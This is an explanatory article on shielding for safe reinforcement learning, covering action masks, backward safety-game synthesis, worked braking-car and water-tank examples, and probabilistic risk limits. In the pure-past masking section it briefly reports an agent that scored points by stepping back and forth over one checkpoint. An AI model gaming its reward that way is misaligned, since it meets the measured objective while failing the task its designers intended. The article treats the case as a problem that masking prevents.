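# Checking Actions for Safety Before They Are Taken in Reinforcement Learning, and What to Do When There Are Too Many to Check

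## What it means to check an action before it is taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Without safeguards, the agent will try harmful actions as well as useful ones. One remedy is a shield, a component that checks the available actions at every step, before the agent takes one, and allows only those after which the agent can still satisfy a safety constraint. A shield can check every action when there are only a handful, but this becomes slow or impossible when there are thousands, or when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Designers then need other methods.

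### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone delivering a package across a city represented as a grid. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and the wind sometimes pushes the drone into a cell it did not aim for.

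The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

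At the start, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. If some mistakes may be permanent and the agent can learn only by acting, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster".

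Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens can teach an agent to avoid bad outcomes only after some have occurred. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. They tested penalties in three Atari games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In two of the games, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Penalised agents caused far fewer, but their rate never appeared to be heading for zero. In Pong, this was because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural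 network to lose old lessons while learning new ones. The agent had to repeat the catastrophe now and then to relearn that it was bad.

More recent experiments show much the same pattern. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Penalties sometimes work eventually. When Könighofer and colleagues added a second drone that tried to collide with the first, the unshielded agent learned over time to avoid it and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it learned this through collisions, which are acceptable in a simulator but would not be if the drones were flying above a street.

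### Unsafe states, dangerous states and safe actions

A state is unsafe if it violates the constraint, as when the drone is inside a building. Looking only one step ahead for unsafe states does not give enough warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, because by the time the next step would carry it over, braking can no longer stop it in time. A state is dangerous if it does not yet violate the constraint but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. All other states are safe.

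Their second example is a hot water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank has not yet overflowed but is already in a dangerous state, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 101 litres before the controller may close the valve. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since opening it at 93 would bring the level to at most 99 in those three seconds.

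An action is safe if the agent can still satisfy the constraint afterwards, either whatever the environment does or with a risk of violating it below a stated limit. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the state in which it is taken. For example, opening the valve is safe at 50 litres but unsafe at 95.

### The shield and where it sits

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that assigns to each state a set of allowed actions. The shielded policy always picks from that set, and it keeps the original policy's choice whenever that choice is allowed. The second condition is called minimum interference. Without it, a shield that never let a drone take off would still meet the definition.

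The word "shield" and the condition that a shield change an output only when it would break a rule both come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small corrective component to a circuit too complex to verify. Their example was a traffic-light controller, whose output the shield would change if, for instance, it showed green to both roads. Ramadge and Wonham (1987) had earlier described a similar idea in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, in which a supervisor restricts a system to permitted sequences of events. The supervisor can disable some events but not others, and should disable as few as possible. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that a reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the paper was not accepted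 until it reached a third journal. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2017. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover to establish which control choices are safe for a system in continuous motion.

In reinforcement learning the shield can stand on either side of the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. (Alshiekh and colleagues call the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed.)

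```
PRE-SHIELD
environment --state--> shield --safe actions--> agent --chosen action--> environment

POST-SHIELD
environment --state--> agent --proposed action--> shield --safe action--> environment
```

Agent and shield both read the state in either arrangement, and the reward goes from the environment back to the agent.

A pre-shield usually delivers its list as an action mask, which has a yes-or-no entry for each action. The learning algorithm sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. The agent still makes the final decision, but this requires checking every action in the current state and using an algorithm that accepts a mask. Several common algorithms do, and Könighofer and colleagues mention masked versions of proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning.

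A post-shield needs to check only the action the agent proposes, which is a major advantage when there are too many actions to list. It works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained. However, the designer must supply a fallback action for when the shield rejects a proposal. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Replacing actions can also interfere with learning, because the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment may leave the system oscillating along the edge of the safe region, a problem that *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to fix. The post-shield must also stay in place after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

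### Why one check per step is enough

The case for shielding rests on a short argument. Let W be the set of states in which the shield permits at least one action, and suppose that three conditions hold:

1. W contains no unsafe state.
2. The agent starts in W.
3. From any state in W, every permitted action leads only to states in W, whatever the environment does.

Then an agent that takes only permitted actions never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

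The proof is by induction on the number of steps. By condition 2, the agent is in W at step 0. Suppose it is in W at step t. By the definition of W, the shield permits at least one action, and the agent takes a permitted one. By condition 3, every possible next state is also in W. So the agent is in W at every step, and by condition 1 it is never in an unsafe state.

This proof does not depend on rewards, training or the quality of the policy, so the guarantee covers even an agent that has learned nothing and acts at random, which is when exploration does the most harm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for episodes of fixed length, in which the final state only has to satisfy the constraint because no action follows it.

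Condition 3 is the most important. The shield must check whether the agent can keep choosing safe actions from the next state. If it checked only whether the next state was itself unsafe, it would let the car drive up to the cliff edge, where no permitted action would remain. An algorithm finds the states that pass this test by working backwards from the unsafe ones.

Fulton and Platzer proved a corresponding theorem for their method and tried it on a simple cruise-control problem in which one car must follow another without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from each of 12,848 starting states. The policy from ordinary Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, crashed in 10,492 runs, while the policy trained with the check never crashed. The theorem rules out collisions but does not guarantee that the agent does its job. In 12,375 runs, the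 policy trained with the check braked so much that it lost the car in front, and it followed steadily in only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning.

### What the check needs and what it can promise

To decide whether condition 3 holds, the shield needs a model of what each action can lead to. The model can be much cruder than the real environment, as long as it is conformant, meaning that it includes every safety-relevant behaviour the real system can show. If it also includes extra behaviours, the check may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, as Krasowski and colleagues explain. If it leaves out a safety-relevant behaviour, the safety proof no longer covers the real system. When Fulton and Platzer added occasional random shifts in the distance between the cars, which their model did not include, the checked policy crashed from a few starting states. Behaviour missing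 from the model can also put an agent in a dangerous state where no safe action is left. The pre-shield that Pranger and Könighofer describe then offers only the least risky actions, which is sensible but does not guarantee safety.

The shield also needs a formal constraint that defines, for every state, whether it is unsafe. "Fly carefully" is too vague for this, but "never enter a cell that contains a building" is precise enough. Timing rules, such as the three-second rule for the valve, also work if the designer adds the time since the last switch to the state.

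Finally, the shield needs the system's current state as input. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. This is easy when the agent observes its own coordinates. When it observes camera images, the shield's guarantee depends on the image recognition, and Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

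The strength of a method's guarantee depends on how much of this a designer can supply. Krasowski and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods by that strength. A hard guarantee, the kind the induction proof gives, means that the agent violates no constraint during or after training, as long as the model is conformant. They judged that only 47 of the 620 papers returned by their literature search met this standard. Even a hard guarantee can cover less than its name suggests. In autonomous driving, for example, designers often weaken the constraint so that collisions made inevitable by other road users do not count as violations.

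A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a violation instead of ruling it out. It suits systems with parts that occasionally fail, such as sensors, where planning for the worst case at every step might leave no permitted action. In the lava experiment, shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% allowed a small number of falls.

Soft constraints do not guarantee any particular level of safety. They include penalties in the reward and methods that add a safety requirement to the training objective. They make violations rarer as training goes on, and they need no model, which is an advantage where nobody can write one. Krasowski and colleagues recommend them for settings where an unsafe action does no great damage.

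## Working out which actions can never lead to an unsafe state

The proof that one check per step is enough assumed a set W of states in which the agent can always remain. Finding W is most of the work of building a shield, and a designer usually does it once, before training starts. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write the safety constraint as a precise rule.
2. If the rule depends on earlier events, turn it into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records the relevant history.
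3. Combine the automaton with the model of the environment, so that each combined state records both.
4. Treat the environment as an opponent that may pick any outcome the model allows.
5. Solve the resulting game by finding every state from which the opponent can force a violation.

### The environment as an opponent

A constraint such as "never hit a building" depends only on the current state, so it needs no automaton. In the delivery example of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone that flies north from a certain cell reaches its intended cell with probability p, and the wind blows it into a building with probability 1 − p. An absolute guarantee must hold however small 1 − p is, so the designer drops the probabilities and keeps only the possible outcomes, as if an opponent picked one after each of the agent's moves. This turns the model into a safety game, which the agent wins if play never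 reaches an unsafe state.

The approach also helps when the designer has too little data to estimate p, or when the environment contains another drone that behaves unpredictably. Its drawback is that it gives a rare gust the same weight as a steady breeze.

A state in the game is dangerous if the opponent can force play from there into an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. For example, a cell is dangerous if the drone can fly only north or east from it and the wind can blow the drone into the building either way. The winning region, W, is the set of states that are neither unsafe nor dangerous.

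### The backward algorithm

The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. In each round, it looks for states where every action lets the opponent reach the set found so far.

```
D ← all unsafe states
repeat
    new ← all states s outside D such that
          every action in s has at least one possible next state in D
    D ← D ∪ new
until new is empty

W ← all states outside D
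for each state s in W:
    permitted(s) ← all actions in s whose possible next states are all in W
```

The last two lines produce the action mask. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm would otherwise have added that state to D. The mask therefore meets two of the three conditions in the earlier proof: W contains no unsafe state, and permitted actions never lead out of W. The designer still has to check that the agent starts in W.

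*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that if a state enters D by round i, the opponent can force a violation from it within i steps. With finitely many states, D must eventually stop growing, so the designer does not have to choose how many steps to look ahead.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe a version that avoids rescanning every state in every round by working on actions instead. It first gives each state every action that cannot cause an immediate violation, and puts states with no such action in a queue. It then takes states from the queue one at a time and deletes every action that might lead to them. If a deletion leaves another state with no actions, that state joins the queue. The algorithm must finish because it can delete each action only once. The actions that remain in the winning region are the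 mask.

### Worked example: a car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is d cells from a wall, with d between 0 and 10, and has a speed v between 0 and 3. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1 within the limits of 0 and 3. It then moves forward by its new speed v′, so the new distance is d − v′, and it crashes if this is negative. There are 11 × 4 = 44 states, plus one unsafe state that stands for every crash. Each action has only one outcome, so the opponent has nothing to choose.

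Round 1 finds the states in which even braking causes a crash. Braking from speed 2 still moves the car one cell, so (d, v) = (0, 2) is dangerous. Braking from speed 3 moves it two cells, so (0, 3) and (1, 3) are also dangerous.

Round 2 adds (2, 3). Holding or accelerating there moves three cells and causes a crash. Braking moves two cells to (0, 2), which is already in the set.

Round 3 adds no dangerous states. The next candidate would be (3, 3), but braking there leads to (1, 2), then (0, 1), then (0, 0), where the car has stopped just in time. The algorithm ends with 4 dangerous states and 40 safe ones.

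If the car is at d = 4 and v = 2 and accelerates, it moves three cells and arrives at (1, 3). It has not crashed yet, so a check that looks only one step ahead would allow the action. But the car would crash on the next step even if it braked, because braking only slows it to speed 2 and it has one cell left. The full check blocks acceleration because (1, 3) is in D. It permits holding speed, which leads to (2, 2), and braking, which leads to (3, 1).

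The whole mask fits in a small table. Each entry is the smallest distance at which the shield permits the action, with the figure for a one-step check in brackets.

| Current speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| 1 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| 2 | 1 (1) | 3 (2) | 6 (3) |
| 3 | 3 (2) | 6 (3) | 6 (3) |

A car that moves v′ cells and then brakes as hard as it can covers v′ + (v′ − 1) + … + 1 cells, so the shield's full check permits a new speed v′ only if d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The 40 safe states have 120 state-action pairs, and the shield blocks 18 of them. A one-step check would catch only the seven that cause an immediate crash and would miss the other 11.

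Suppose the road is slippery, so that whenever the car moves, the opponent can make it slide one extra cell. Stopping from speed 3 can then take five cells instead of three, and stopping from speed 2 can take two instead of one. The same algorithm now finds seven dangerous states: (0, 2), (1, 2), and every state with speed 3 and a distance of 4 or less. The designer changes only the list of possible outcomes, and the algorithm computes the longer braking distances.

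### Rules that depend on history

The car's state contains all the information needed to check the rule. But in the earlier water-tank example, you can't tell from the tank's level alone whether the valve has kept its setting for three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Another formula applies the same rule to opening, and two more require the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres.

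All four are safety properties in the technical sense, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. For any such formula, an algorithm can build a safety automaton. This machine reads the events one by one and moves to an error state as soon as the rule is broken. For the valve, it only has to remember the current setting and how long the valve has kept it:

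| Automaton state | If the valve is open next | If the valve is closed next |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | Open for 2 seconds | Error |
| Open for 2 seconds | Open for 3 seconds or more | Error |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Open for 3 seconds or more | Closed for 1 second |

Three mirror-image rows cover the closed valve. The designer then pairs each automaton state with each water level to form a combined game. Its unsafe states are those with an overflow, a dry tank or the automaton's error state, and the backward algorithm runs as before.

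The shield finds its limit of 93 litres for opening the valve by working backwards. The pair "98 litres, open for 2 seconds" is dangerous because closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open could bring the level to 100. In the next round, "96 litres, open for 1 second" becomes dangerous too, since the valve must stay open and the level could reach 98. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres could lead to that second pair, so the mask removes that action. The state with 94 litres and a closed valve is itself safe, because the valve can stay closed.

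Closing the valve is likewise forbidden when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen. The full game has 602 states, counting all violations as one state and all departures from the model as another.

Other history rules concern how fast something changes. A car's speed is the difference between two successive positions, its acceleration depends on three positions, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on four. For such rules, Cano and colleagues keep a short list of recent states instead of an automaton. A rule about the k-th difference involves k + 1 successive states, but the shield stores only the last k, because the remaining one is the possible next state. They also prove that in some games the shield needs all k. Including v in the braking car's state has the same effect as remembering its previous position.

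### Pure-past action masking

*Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) notes that the size of the automaton for a temporal-logic formula is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the formula's length. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, propose a lighter method that needs neither a game nor a model of the environment. The designer writes one formula for each action, stating what must have happened so far for the action to be allowed. The formulas use operators such as "yesterday", for the previous step, and "since", for something that has held ever since an earlier event.

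Whether one of these formulas is true depends only on the current observations and on whether each of its parts was true one step earlier. The mask therefore stores one true-or-false value for each part, rather than the whole history, and updates these values at every step. The work per step does not grow as the run gets longer.

The method suits rules that translate directly into conditions on actions. In one test, a boat-racing game, the agent earns points for crossing checkpoints clockwise. An ordinary learning agent learned to earn points by stepping back and forth over a single checkpoint instead of completing laps. The mask allows a move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, with similar rules for the other directions, and an agent using it learned to sail round the track. In another test, a robot serving drinks and snacks must not give alcohol to children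 or serve any guest the same kind of item twice. A method that only added rewards for obeying the rules led to a median of 164.5 violations, while the mask rules out violations by construction.

The method's main weakness is that it does not compute the consequences of actions. The designer has to work them out by hand and put the results in the formulas. For the water tank, Varricchione and colleagues write the limits of 93 and 4 litres directly into the conditions for "open" and "close", although solving the game produces these same numbers.

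Such conditions are easy to get wrong. The printed formula for "open" requires a level of at most 93 whenever the valve is to be open, even if it is already open. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 a second later. The mask then forbids "open" because the level is above 93 and "close" because the valve has been open for only one second, so no action remains. The limit of 93 should apply only when a closed valve is being opened, and a limit of 97 is enough for keeping it open. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, but a designer using their method has to verify this separately. The backward algorithm ensures it for every state in W.

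They also prove that past-time masks can express any restriction that a shield can, provided the mask can observe the same information. The proof translates a finished shield into formulas, so it does not show how to avoid the lookahead when a problem requires it.

### What minimum interference means

For absolute guarantees, minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if permitting it would let the opponent force a violation. The mask from the backward algorithm has this property. If the mask blocks an action, the opponent can respond to it by moving into D and then force an unsafe state, so no shield that permits the action can give the same guarantee.

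Game theorists call such a mask a maximally permissive strategy because it contains every strategy that is certain to win. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, point out that a maximally permissive strategy exists for every safety property the agent can enforce. An agent restricted to this strategy can still follow any safe policy, including the best one.

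The claim holds only relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far exists in which the action creates a risk the agent cannot later remove. In the real environment, the action may be safe. For example, a shield computed for the slippery road forbids the braking car to accelerate from speed 1 to speed 2 at a distance of 3 or 4 cells, but on a dry road accelerating would be safe at both distances. A shield computed from a more precise model would permit both actions, but the model would take more work to build and often need more states.

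Minimum interference can also be impossible when a rule requires something to happen eventually. Wen and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent earns a reward of 10 for each step it takes in the first state and nothing in the second, but it must eventually move to the second. It can stay in the first state for any finite number of steps without breaking the rule, but not forever. A mask that always permits staying does not enforce the rule, and any mask that forces the agent out after a fixed number of steps is stricter than necessary, so there is no most permissive mask that enforces the rule.

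One remedy is to set a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. Wen and colleagues measured how a deadline affects performance, using a robot on a 3 × 3 grid that had to avoid another robot and keep returning to one of two cells. The robot's worst-case discounted reward could not exceed 10. Its best learned value was 8.09 when it had to return within 4 moves and 9.86 when it had to return within 20. Learning took 276 seconds with the longer limit, compared with about 10 seconds with the shorter one. A permissive strategy without a move counter reached only 5.74.

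### When no action is safe

If the backward algorithm puts the starting state in D, the opponent can force a violation from there, and no shield can absolutely guarantee safety. This can easily happen when the opponent is too strong. In the braking example, suppose the car's brakes may fail at any step, leaving its speed unchanged. The opponent can make them fail every time, so all 33 states in which the car is moving become dangerous. A shield then exists only for a car that starts parked, and it must never let the car move.

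A designer in this position has to change the problem. One option is to limit the opponent. If the brakes can fail at most once in a run, the car needs at most six cells to stop from speed 3, so it can drive again. The state must then record whether the brakes have already failed. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible, for example by accepting a small risk. The designer can also check whether the rules contradict each other. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that expands the temporal formulas over successive steps to find a simple explanation of why no shield can satisfy them.

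An agent that starts in W can still run out of safe actions if the environment does something the model leaves out. The algorithm's mask doesn't cover states outside W, so the designer has to add a fallback action for them. For a drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest landing. In the braking car's state (2, 3), a crash is certain, but the car hits the wall at speed 1 if it brakes twice and at speed 3 if it holds.

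The fallback is especially important in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction. Their game counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield therefore permits every action once it detects a departure. This makes sense mathematically, but on a real machine it would remove the protection just when something unexpected had happened.

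In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) try to repair the rules while the system is running. In their example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. A shield for these two rules exists only on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, because if they did, every action would break a rule.

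In their system, a monitor watches for events that contradict the assumptions. When it detects one, the agent pauses and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no shield exists under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the safety rules too, and the system then computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

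The agents trained in mines where the assumption held and were then tested in mines where it did not. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules but allowed every action when the rules conflicted, the agents complied throughout training but failed in the tests. With the repairing shield, they complied in both, at nearly the same reward (−765 compared with −747).

Success in these tests meant obeying the repaired rules, which allow the mine to flood while methane is present. That is probably the right choice for a mine, but the theorem behind the method guarantees only that the new rules are achievable and no stricter than the old ones, not that the program will preserve the most important rule. A designer using automatic repair would have to mark in advance any rule that the program must never weaken.

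## Setting a limit on risk when safety cannot be certain

A worst-case shield, which plans for every possible failure, never lets the car with unreliable brakes move, even if the brakes fail only once in a million attempts. A shield that accounts for probabilities can permit actions that might lead to a violation, as long as the chance of one stays below a set limit.

A limit on risk is easy to apply to a single action but much harder for a whole run, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

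### Calculating the risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Designers usually count only violations within a horizon of h steps. Let mₕ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. The formula that Pranger and Könighofer use is then

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · mₕ₋₁(s′),

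where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of mₕ(s) is the smallest of these risks among the actions in s. It is always 1 for an unsafe state, and with no steps left it is 0 for every other state. An algorithm can therefore start at zero steps and work up to h:

```
for each state s:
    m[0][s] ← 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0

for k = 1, 2, ..., h:
    for each state s:
        if s is unsafe:
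            m[k][s] ← 1
        else:
            for each action a in s:
                risk[k][s, a] ← sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × m[k−1][s′]
            m[k][s] ← smallest risk[k][s, a]

for each state s that is not unsafe:
    permitted(s) ← all actions a with risk[h][s, a] ≤ limit
```

The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. A shield can instead calculate risks at run time for the states just ahead, rather than computing every risk before training.

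Suppose the car's brakes fail 1% of the time, leaving its speed unchanged. The car is four cells from the wall at speed 2, and the horizon is ten steps.

| Action | What happens next | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99%: 3 cells left at speed 1; 1%: 2 cells left at speed 2 | 0.01% |
| Hold | 2 cells left at speed 2 | 1.01% |
| Accelerate | 1 cell left at speed 3 | 100% |

The risk of holding comes from the state with two cells left at speed 2, where the car's safest action is to brake. If the brakes fail there, the car reaches the last cell at speed 2 and cannot avoid the wall. If they work, the car crashes only if they then fail twice in a row, which has a 0.01% chance of happening. The shield permits both braking and holding with a limit of 5%, but only braking with a limit of 1%, and the worst-case shield would permit neither.

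### Absolute and relative limits

The limits of 5% and 1% are absolute, meaning that they are the same in every state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their δ-shield permits action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting δ to 1 permits only the safest actions, setting it to 0 permits everything, and setting it to 0.1 permits actions with up to ten times the lowest risk.

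A δ-shield uses a relative limit so that it always permits the safest action, even in states where every action is risky. An absolute limit of 1%, for example, would block every action when the car is three cells from the wall at speed 3, because even braking then carries a 3% risk.

However, a ratio can be too strict when the risks are tiny. At four cells and speed 2, holding is 100 times as risky as braking, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.1 blocks it even though its risk is only about 1%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action unless δ is 0. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for this reason, δ-shields behaved just like worst-case shields on their test problems. They also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

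### How permitted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step task to show what can go wrong. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which has no risk, and action B, which has a 10% chance of causing a violation. The total probability of a violation must not exceed 10%, so an agent that takes B only once meets the requirement.

Suppose a shield applies the 10% limit to each step separately. At the first step, the risk of B is 10%, because the agent could choose A from then on, so the shield permits B. If no violation follows, the same is true at the next step. An agent that takes B at all four steps causes a violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 20 steps, the probability would be about 88%.

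The shield calculates risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but it doesn't require this, so the risks it permits at each step can add up. A worst-case shield doesn't have this problem because it permits no risk at any step.

Könighofer and colleagues compare three designs:

| Design | Highest total risk in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permit B whenever the agent could still meet the limit by acting safely afterwards | 34% | The limit does not hold for the whole run |
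| Permit B only if the agent has not taken it before | 10% | The shield is hard to compute and blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm |
| Never permit B | 0% | In other problems, this approach can block every action even though a safe policy exists |

They choose the first design because it permits any action after which the agent can still satisfy the constraint, as worst-case shields do. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which assumes that the agent will make the riskiest choices afterwards. In the four-step task, this alternative would block even A at the first step, because taking B at the other three steps would bring the risk to 27%.

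The second design is based on a permissive policy, which gives the agent a set of actions in each state and guarantees that the requirement holds whichever ones the agent picks. If the sets depend only on the current state, a permissive policy for the four-step task can permit B at only one step.

A designer cannot build such a policy simply by pooling safe ones because, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) points out, policies that are safe individually can become unsafe in combination. For example, taking B only at the first step or only at the second is safe, but a shield that permits B at both steps allows a total risk of 19%.

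The designer therefore has to decide which safe choices to give up. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) assign a penalty to each blocked action and look for the sets of allowed actions with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their method uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. It finds increasingly permissive solutions, so the designer can stop it early and still have a safe solution.

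### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a safety level, which works like a budget of risk for the whole run. The budget q starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides what budget q(s′) it will have in each possible next state s′. The shield imposes two conditions:

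1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget: Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q.
2. Each new budget q(s′) must be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′.

An unsafe state has β = 1, so the agent must assign it a budget of 1. The first condition prevents the average budget from rising above its starting value. The probability of a violation therefore cannot exceed the overall limit. The second condition ensures that the agent always has enough budget left for at least one action.

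In the four-step task, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. Taking A leaves the budget unchanged. Taking B, which has a 10% chance of a violation, uses all of it, so the agent must choose A from then on. The agent can also randomise. If it takes B with probability one quarter at every step, the total risk is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6%, which is within the limit.

The agent can also divide its budget unevenly. Suppose it has 5% left and two next states are equally likely. It can assign 0% to one state, if that state has a risk-free policy, and 10% to the other, where taking a risk would bring a large reward.

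β must be an upper bound on the true risk, because an underestimate would make the guarantee false. For runs of unlimited length, the usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant, interval iteration, to get an upper bound. They prove that when β is exact, the best policy their shield permits is also the best of all policies that meet the limit.

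They tested the method in these environments:

| Environment | States | Actions | Maximum steps per episode | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 2 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Grid with bombs, small | 81 | 4 | 100 | 5% |
| Grid with bombs, large | 900 | 4 | 250 | 5% |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 4 | 600 | 1% |
| Pac-Man | Over 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty but must not use the fast download rate more than 20 times. The number of states for Pac-Man leaves out the coins, which affect the reward but not safety.

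Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents using proximal policy optimization (PPO), with and without the shield. They also tested two methods that train an agent to satisfy a constraint but do not guarantee that it will do so during training. PPO-Lagrangian penalises violations and adjusts the penalty as the agent learns. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep each policy update within the constraint.

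The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in every environment. Both appeared to learn the constraint but earned poor rewards, perhaps because they converge slowly when the limit is strict. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the direct route was too risky and it had to find a longer one.

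Learning is slower partly because the method requires the agent to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. The designer also needs to know the probabilities of all safety-relevant events, although later methods, such as the one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), estimate them from data.

### Guaranteeing a limit without a budget

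Heck and colleagues examine what a shield can guarantee if the agent does not declare a budget and the shield sees only the states it visits and the choices it makes. They would like such a shield to have two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of a violation stays within the limit.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** if a policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

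Worst-case shields have both properties, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield with both.

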